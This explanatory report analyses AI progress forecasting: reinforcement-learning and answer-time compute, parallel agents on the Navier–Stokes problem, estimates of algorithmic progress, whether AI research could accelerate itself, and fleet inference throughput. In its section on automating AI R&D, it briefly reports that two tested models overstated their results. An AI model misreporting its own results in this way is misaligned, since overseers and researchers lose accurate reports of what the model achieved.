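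The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. A developer can raise it by starting from a better pre-trained model or writing harder problems, so if gains flatten in one experiment, that doesn't mean reinforcement learning in general has stopped improving models. The experiments were also far smaller than a frontier training run.

The total compute budget also limits how fast reinforcement learning can grow. Suppose that pre-training takes 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099, or 5.5 times as much. Developers could therefore scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed the two stages using about equal compute, and at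 that point a developer can only grow reinforcement learning as fast as it grows the whole training budget. Progress that depended on the rapid early scaling should then slow, unless the developer finds better methods or training problems.

### Compute spent while answering

A reasoning model uses more compute when it writes a longer chain of reasoning. Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that lets users limit how long it reasons, show how the extra tokens affected its performance.

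| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Score on OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22% |
| 16,000 | 47% |
| 32,000 | 53% |
| 64,000 | 58% |

The first 16,000 tokens more than doubled the score. After that, each doubling of the limit added five or six points, so the gain per token roughly halved each time. The model doesn't always use its full limit, so the score may rise somewhat more steeply with the number of tokens actually used. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems, the model scored 3% both without reasoning and with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

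Better models gain more from the same limit on reasoning tokens. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on OTIS Mock AIME by 42 points, from 36% to 78%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 31 points. With the same limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10% on FrontierMath and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3%. Training compute and answer-time compute are therefore partly substitutes, but a developer can't replace a much better model by giving a weak one more reasoning tokens.

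An operator can also run many attempts side by side. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a *p* = 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts do worse, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a model 250 tries at each of a set of software problems. It fixed 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each try, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them, but there were many that the model could not fix however often it tried.

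Making many attempts also requires a way to identify the correct one. Software tests can do this for code repairs, and a proof checker can do it for theorems. Where no such check exists, the usual substitute is to choose the most common answer, but Brown and colleagues found that this method stopped improving after several hundred attempts. OpenAI's figures for o1 show a similar pattern. On the 2024 AIME contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt and 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was chosen. Using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised the score to 93%, a gain of 19 points over one attempt for a thousand times as much compute.

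### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used parallel agents on a far larger scale to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down even if the motion starts smoothly, by constructing a flow, driven by a smooth outside force, whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

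According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, an average of at most 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents.

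In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) priced all 300 billion output tokens from the wider effort, which included other problems, at $15 million using GPT-6 Astra's public rates. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives gave a figure of "millions of dollars", which fits this estimate, but the agents ran on an unreleased model whose real cost is unknown. At $4.50 an hour for each H100e, $6.5 million would rent about 16,000 H100e, or about 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, for 88 hours.

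The 10,000 agents worked in groups whose members could message each other, and they sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's researchers told some groups to look for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others to look for a breakdown. The researchers used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

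Nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, and found a breakdown there. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. The Euler work took about 5,000 agent-hours and the Navier–Stokes work took up to 880,000, or roughly 180 times as many.

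Nobody outside OpenAI can derive a scaling curve from that ratio or tell how much the last 9,000 agents added, because the company hasn't published what 1,000 would have achieved with the same model and hints. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and a weaker one might have failed with any number of agents. OpenAI also began after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, which suggested that the effort was worthwhile. The rumors concerned work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and the credit is disputed.

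The run is better evidence of what kinds of work compute can do than of how much results improve with more of it. It shows that agents can divide a very hard problem between them and use one another's partial results, at least when a machine can check the answer. A developer with millions of H100e could run many such efforts at once, but it is much less certain how many would succeed, since OpenAI reported only two solutions from a list that included all the open Millennium problems.

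### Faster progress since reasoning models

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score among reasoning models has risen 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Among other models, it rose 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Both rates come from straight lines fitted to the models that set a record in their category, 13 reasoning models and 10 others. By the five-point rule, a rise of 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about 7 each year, and a rise of 6 points by about 2.3.

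The only safe conclusion from comparing these rates with the growth in training compute is that the gain per tenfold increase in compute isn't fixed. Training compute grew 5× a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a tenfold increase went with about 9 points before reasoning models and 20 points after. A forecaster who had measured this gain in early 2024 and assumed it would hold would have underestimated the next two years' progress by more than half.

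The comparison can't isolate the cause, because several things changed within a few months of one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists more compute spent on answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Some of these changes add compute, while others improve methods. The 5× trend excludes compute spent on answers, so dividing ECI points by training compute attributes to training gains that came from elsewhere.

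Even the date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the speed-up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizon in October 2024. How Epoch AI sorts the models also matters. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower trend line ends in February 2025. Nobody knows how that trend would have continued if developers had put all their new compute into pre-training.

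The evidence for the speed-up is fairly strong. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. On the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine learning problems, with no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

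The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Models may gain less than 14 points a year on work that is hard to check automatically.

The latest scores, however, suggest a faster rate. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in early November 2026, the record rose 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 a year. The growth beyond 14 points a year came after the summer. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model beat it in the data through mid-August. As late as October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put two of the strongest models at 166 in an issue of *The Epoch Brief*. A single jump isn't enough to establish a new rate. For now, 14 points a year is a reasonable central forecast, and 19 is a plausible high case.

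## Separating the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods

Developers have increased training compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a forecaster who plots capability against compute attributes the gains from both to compute. Since reasoning models appeared, training compute has grown about 5× a year, and the record ECI score has risen about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But if better methods helped as much each year as tripling the compute would have, the combined effect was that of 15× more compute a year, and a tenfold increase in compute alone adds only about 12 points. A forecaster who used the 20-point figure would then overestimate how much a developer would gain by scaling up last year's methods.

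### Effective compute

To put compute and methods on one scale, researchers ask how much compute a better method saves. Suppose that an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of capability and a new one needs 10²⁴. The new method has an efficiency gain of 3. As Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), effective compute is then

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

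Algorithmic progress is the yearly growth in the efficiency gain. The name is a little misleading, because the gain also includes better training data. The formula assumes that a method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is probably wrong for some of the most important methods.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

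The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that pre-training methods became about 3× more efficient each year. It is based on a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Over about a decade, methods became some 22,000 times more efficient, while physical compute grew about ten-million-fold. Measured on a log scale, better methods accounted for 38% of the growth in effective compute, which is the product of the two.

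That estimate relies on the assumption that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make progress look as much as nine times faster than it was. The estimate is also out of date because it covers only the period before reasoning models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, applied a simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level so far and fitted a line to the decline over time. It estimated that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged.

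A trend line fitted to so few models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked backward from the growth of METR's time horizon and estimated 3.5×.

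| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's personal guess) | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10× | 2–50× |

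Other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another team's estimate of about 3×, derived from falling prices. The ranges overlap so much that "severalfold a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### Catching up is easier than leading

The MIRI figure measures how quickly developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. Unlike the developer of the strongest model, they know that their goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the language model BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT couldn't have been made without BERT.

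We can test whether the catch-up rate also fits the frontier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that ECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, methods improving 60× a year would raise the record ECI score by 27 points a year even if training compute never grew. The record has actually risen 14 to 19 points a year. The 15-point estimate may credit compute with some gains from methods, which would make it too high, but the error would have to be very large for 60× to fit.

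The same conversion shows why it is hard to estimate how fast methods are improving at the frontier. A rise of 14 points a year takes 8.6× growth in effective compute. Methods contributed only 1.7× if training compute grew 5× a year, but the whole 8.6× if the largest training runs stopped growing after Grok 4. Developers don't publish the training compute figures needed to determine how much methods contributed.

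The catch-up rate is still the right one for forecasting when smaller companies might match today's best model, but not how good the best model will be by then. If a capability took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it first appeared, a rate of 16× a year means another developer could reach it with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later.

### Better data and larger scale

If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this puzzling because the two models have fairly similar designs.

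Better data could explain part of this progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues that developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic data aimed at the skills they want. Meta's older Llama 2 probably still beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from the big AI developers. A developer can buy better data without a larger training run, so this kind of progress could continue even if compute growth slowed.

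The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Adding all of them to an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before 2017, made it 7.9 times more efficient. This was less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlap.

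The largest change was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
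|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7× |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both save more compute as models grow. At a scale as small as 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might yield only a 20× gain, less than the gain from better chips over the same period.

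The measured rate of progress can therefore depend on which older model is used for comparison. Suppose a developer finds no new methods but trains a larger model every year, always using a Transformer that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get larger, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, which means zero progress. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% as if it were separate from compute growth would count that growth twice.

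The LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and includes no experiments on data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in how steeply models improve with scale had been negligible. But that analysis relied on published models, and hardly anyone has trained an old design at a modern scale, so even small controlled experiments are better evidence on this question.

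If methods pay off only at scale, developers need compute to discover them as well as use them. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. A method can also look bad in small runs but work well in large ones, and a developer that runs only small tests would discard it.

### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on the idea that compute drives methods. They start with two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute *C* and the efficiency of methods *A*:

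*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second says how quickly methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much research speeds up as *E* grows. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research.

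The derivation has three steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ. Methods therefore settle at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
2. The horizon's growth rate equals the combined growth rate of training compute and methods, multiplied by *s*, the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
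3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate, which gives

growth rate of horizon = *s* × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and R&D compute grew at steady exponential rates, so *s* must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year. At half that rate, it doubles every 14 months and grows 1.8× a year, which is the square root of 3.3.

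Whitfill and colleagues checked whether *s* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size and data were balanced. But the researchers estimated most of the horizons indirectly from other benchmarks, and the gains leveled off slightly for the largest models.

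That is decent evidence for the first equation, but it doesn't test the second, because methods don't change within a family. The claim that slower compute growth would also slow the discovery of methods is an assumption.

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. Models would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than under the simple trend.

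The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which puts it 2.3 doublings, or 16 months, behind at the old pace. If growth slows to a third of its old rate, the same progress takes four years. That adds almost three years to the delay, about the difference between the two projections. If the gains from compute also shrink as models grow, as results from the largest models weakly suggested, the delays get longer.

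Progress is already ahead of the forecast dates. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's 50% horizon was roughly estimated at 200 hours, which is more than a month of work. That estimate could be too high, but the simple trend didn't reach one month until 2029.

The rule of proportional growth also looks doubtful. OpenAI's R&D compute roughly tripled in 2025, close to its earlier pace, but ECI rose at a rate that corresponds to the time horizon growing 7× a year, up from 3.3× on the old trend. Something other than faster growth in R&D compute must have caused the speed-up. One candidate, which the equations leave out, is the compute that reasoning models use to produce answers.

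### Can AI researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their second equation rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix relaxes the assumption by making research effort a mix of labor *L* and experimental compute:

research effort = *L*^0.67 × *E*^0.33

With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This result depends on labor continuing to grow at the pace of hiring. If R&D compute had been growing 3.3× a year, the same formula implies that labor growing about 5.5× a year would cancel the slowdown.

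AI agents could supply that growth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human work, up from less than one day in June 2026. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, total research labor would have more than doubled within months. A day of agent work is surely worth less than that on average, but total research labor is clearly growing.

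How much this helps depends on whether labor can substitute for compute. In the formula above, 100 times as much labor raises research effort 22-fold with no extra chips. But suppose half of a project's time goes into work that agents can do 100 times faster and half into waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of its former time, so it finishes only 1.98 times as fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this argument, known in computing as Amdahl's law.

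Researchers don't know which picture is more accurate. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure substitution between labor and compute by comparing how AI developers responded when the relative cost of the two changed, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips supports fewer useful experiments every year, and extra researchers help less.

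Cunningham and colleagues also worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

return on research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of methods growth > 1

The return on research is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are estimated at about 3× a year, so the return is 1. Using the earlier figure of 6.5, each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

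Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost from using Claude over a period in which its models gained about 16 points, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Self-reported boosts are probably too high, so the true figure is probably even further below the threshold. But the gain per point also seems to be rising, so a past average could understate the current gain.

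The answer depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3×, the return on research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the estimated 9% exceeds. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3×, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but it gives no good reason to assume it.

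Direct tests of AI agents doing research are less encouraging for now. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models were asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it. With thousands of dollars of GPU time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. The experiment covered only one method and used an early version of the test, so it doesn't show how often agents would succeed across research as a whole.

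Agents do better when the goal is a number they can check quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that one system sped up a piece of chip software by more than 15% over the best human version. The title compares agents to pickers who quickly clear the low branches. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Muon training method, a deeper idea from human research, cut training time by 21%.

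Easy improvements can still produce a burst of progress, which ends when agents reach a limit. For example, software that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. Large numbers of agents also have to divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that this coordination could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers.

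### Four times the compute for twice the pace

A forecast needs a number for how much research speeds up with more compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of agreements to pause AI development, uses

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

The exponent is the research elasticity. At one half, quadrupling the compute doubles the pace of research, and a hundred times the compute makes it ten times faster. If compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every year. Gan assumed the value of one half rather than estimating it, so it is best treated as a middle case between research whose pace doesn't depend on compute and research that speeds up in proportion to it.

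Productivity is a separate factor because better models make each chip-hour of research more useful. In Gan's scenario, productivity rises tenfold between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If ideas get harder to find, productivity falls instead, and developers need more and more compute to keep methods improving at a steady rate.

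Suppose growth in training compute slows from 5× a year to 2.5×, the rate at which chip sales have been growing. The table assumes that methods had been improving 3× a year and that ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

| What happens to methods | Growth of methods | Growth of effective compute | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute | 3× | 15× | 14 |
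| Methods continue at the old rate | 3× | 7.5× | 10 |
| Methods slow in proportion to compute | 1.9× | 4.7× | 8 |
| AI researchers make up the difference | 6× | 15× | 14 |

For the last row to hold, methods would have to improve 1.63 times as fast on a log scale (ln 6 / ln 3). With an elasticity of one half, that would take 1.63², or about 2.7 times, as much research compute. Alternatively, AI agents could make the same compute 63% more productive. Until agents get better at inventing methods, the safer forecast for a slowdown of this size is 8 to 10 points a year, and 14 is a reasonable high case.

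## Calculating how much work a fleet can serve

A fleet's total FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many requests it can answer, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) accounts for this delay when it estimates how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all served Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

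By then Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The calculation assumes they are all in NVL72 racks, whose fast links let 72 chips run one model together.

| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit rate (FLOP/s) | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.08 × 10¹⁸ |
| Memory | 13.4 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes/s | 576 terabytes/s |
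| Racks sold by end of 2025 | 27,000 | 21,000 |

### Prefill and decode

Inference starts with prefill, in which the chips process all the request's tokens at once. They store some results for each token in the KV cache (short for keys and values), so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. In the next stage, decode, the chips generate the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

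Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, because the chips fetch each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, so multiplying takes longer than fetching. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, because the chips fetch the parameters and the KV cache again for every token they write.

To estimate how long either stage takes, work out both times and keep the longer one:

time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

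This works because a chip can do one layer's multiplications while it fetches the next layer's parameters. Even without this overlap, the shorter of the two times hardly matters if the other is much longer.

### From batch size to tokens per second

Suppose a GB200 rack serves a batch of *B* requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. These requests are slightly longer than the average on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models.

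Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, but processing each token uses 32 billion of them, with two operations per parameter. Reading an 8,000-token prompt, a step called prefill, therefore takes 2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 8,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak rate. Attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request.

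At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Fetching them once during prefill takes 500 / 576,000 of a second, or 0.87 milliseconds, regardless of batch size. Writing each request's KV cache, about 280 megabytes, adds only 0.0005 milliseconds.

During decode, each token uses 32 billion parameters, but different tokens use different ones, so a large batch needs nearly all of the model's parameters at every step. Reading these 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds. Reading each request's KV cache 1,000 times takes about another 0.5 milliseconds.

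**Decode, arithmetic.** This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per request.

Operators can overlap the stages. While the rack waits for memory during one batch's decode, it can use the idle arithmetic units on the next batch's prefill, a technique called chunked prefill. The times for the two stages then add up separately for arithmetic and for data:

compute time = 1.0*B* + 0.5*B* = 1.5*B* milliseconds

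data-movement time ≈ 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

| Requests in batch | Compute time | Data-movement time | Rack output (tokens/s) | Speed per user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to 869 requests, extra users are nearly free, because the rack has to fetch the parameters anyway. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and a bigger batch only makes each user wait longer. (Epoch AI also gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds. With that figure, the crossover would be at about 1,090 requests and the ceiling at about 770,000 tokens a second.)

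Another common technique, speculative decoding, reduces the number of reads from memory. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode throughput at a given batch size but raises total throughput only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. It also doesn't raise throughput once arithmetic is the limit. With speculative decoding and a more careful treatment of attention, the estimate for a GB200 rack is 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second.

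### Checking the model against real runs

No real rack reaches its peak rates. Epoch AI corrected for this with data from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis that records how fast real systems serve models under many settings. The analysts took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, and adjusted three numbers until the predicted speeds were as close as possible to the measured ones:

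- compute efficiency, or utilization, came out at 65%;
- bandwidth efficiency came out at 30%, which is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between chips;
- fixed delay came out at 5 milliseconds for each step of decode.

The three can be estimated separately from the data because they matter in different runs. The fixed delay matters most when a rack serves few users, and compute efficiency when it serves many.

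The corrections reduce a GB200 rack's output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. At 65% efficiency, each request needs 1.5 / 0.65, or 2.3 milliseconds of arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, so the rack has 28.6 seconds to finish a 1,000-token reply. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per step, the fixed delay takes 1.7 seconds (333 steps of 5 milliseconds). The remaining 26.9 seconds are enough for about 11,700 requests, which works out to about 410,000 tokens a second over the full 28.6 seconds.

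The best batch is therefore much larger than 869, because a larger batch spreads the fixed delay over more users. It is also larger than any batch in the data, and the highest-throughput InferenceX runs of this model used far fewer than 72 chips, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation. Before the corrections, the calculation overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the high-throughput runs.

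Multiplying by 27,000 racks gives 10.8 billion tokens a second for the GB200s. The GB300s bring the total to about 20 billion.

### Why long requests use up a fleet

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for two longer requests. Coding agents send about 25,000 input tokens in an average request, and a long session can reach several hundred thousand.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output from all GB200s and GB300s (tokens/s) | Input and output combined (tokens/s) |
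|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The same chips produce one-fortieth as much output when each request has 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000. Most of the drop comes from processing the longer input, since each request contains about 14 times as many tokens in all. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from attention. Processing 16 times as much input takes 16 times as much arithmetic with the parameters but about 256 times as much for attention, because each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones.

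A forecaster can't tell how many chips a service needs from its token output alone. Agents are a growing share of the work. Nvidia cites OpenRouter data showing that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) gives OpenRouter's totals as 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people.

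The 500 million figure is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new. Each time an agent runs a tool or edits a file, it sends the model the same long conversation with a little added at the end. If the KV cache still holds the first 120,000 of 128,000 tokens, the chips have to process only the last 8,000. This cuts the arithmetic with parameters by a factor of 16 and the attention arithmetic by only about 8, since the new tokens still have to be compared with the old ones.

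To get that saving, the operator has to store the cache. At 35 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes, and it holds that memory while the agent waits for a tool to finish. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which two companies, WEKA and Nebius, ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300 chips. When the cache had to fit in the chips' own memory, 60% of the prefill work was on text the server had already processed. Adding a shared store on solid-state drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells storage, so it had a reason to pick a workload on which storage helps, but the size of the effect shows how much a token estimate depends on whether the operator can keep the cache.

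### Throughput and speed

An operator can also increase total output by serving each user more slowly, so a throughput figure means little without the speed each user gets. In November 2026 the benchmark group MLCommons published results for a Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack that follows the GB300. Nexithon Technologies reports that it produced about 49,000 tokens a second with 1,536 requests at once, but each user got 32 tokens a second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first word. With five requests, total output fell to about 800 tokens a second, while each user got 161 and nine in ten waited less than a fifth of a second.

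Those results aren't comparable with the 400,000 tokens a second estimated for a GB200 rack, because throughput also depends on the model, the length of the requests and the number of chips in the test. Goodput, the number of requests completed each second within a set limit on delay, is a better measure for an operator because it falls past a certain load even as throughput keeps rising.

### The Inference Performance Index

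To add up the capacity of a fleet of different chips, a forecaster needs to know how much work each kind can serve. The Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026, rates chips in GB300-equivalents on fixed agent workloads. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 can serve about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, although its peak 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times as high.

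Memory explains much of that gap. An H100 server has eight chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Kimi K2.6's parameters would take up 500 gigabytes, and the rest could hold the KV caches of 31 conversations of 128,000 tokens, or about four per chip. A GB300 rack has about 20.2 terabytes left after it loads the parameters, enough for 4,500 such conversations, or 63 per chip. That is a 16-fold difference per chip, before counting the GB300's faster memory and arithmetic.

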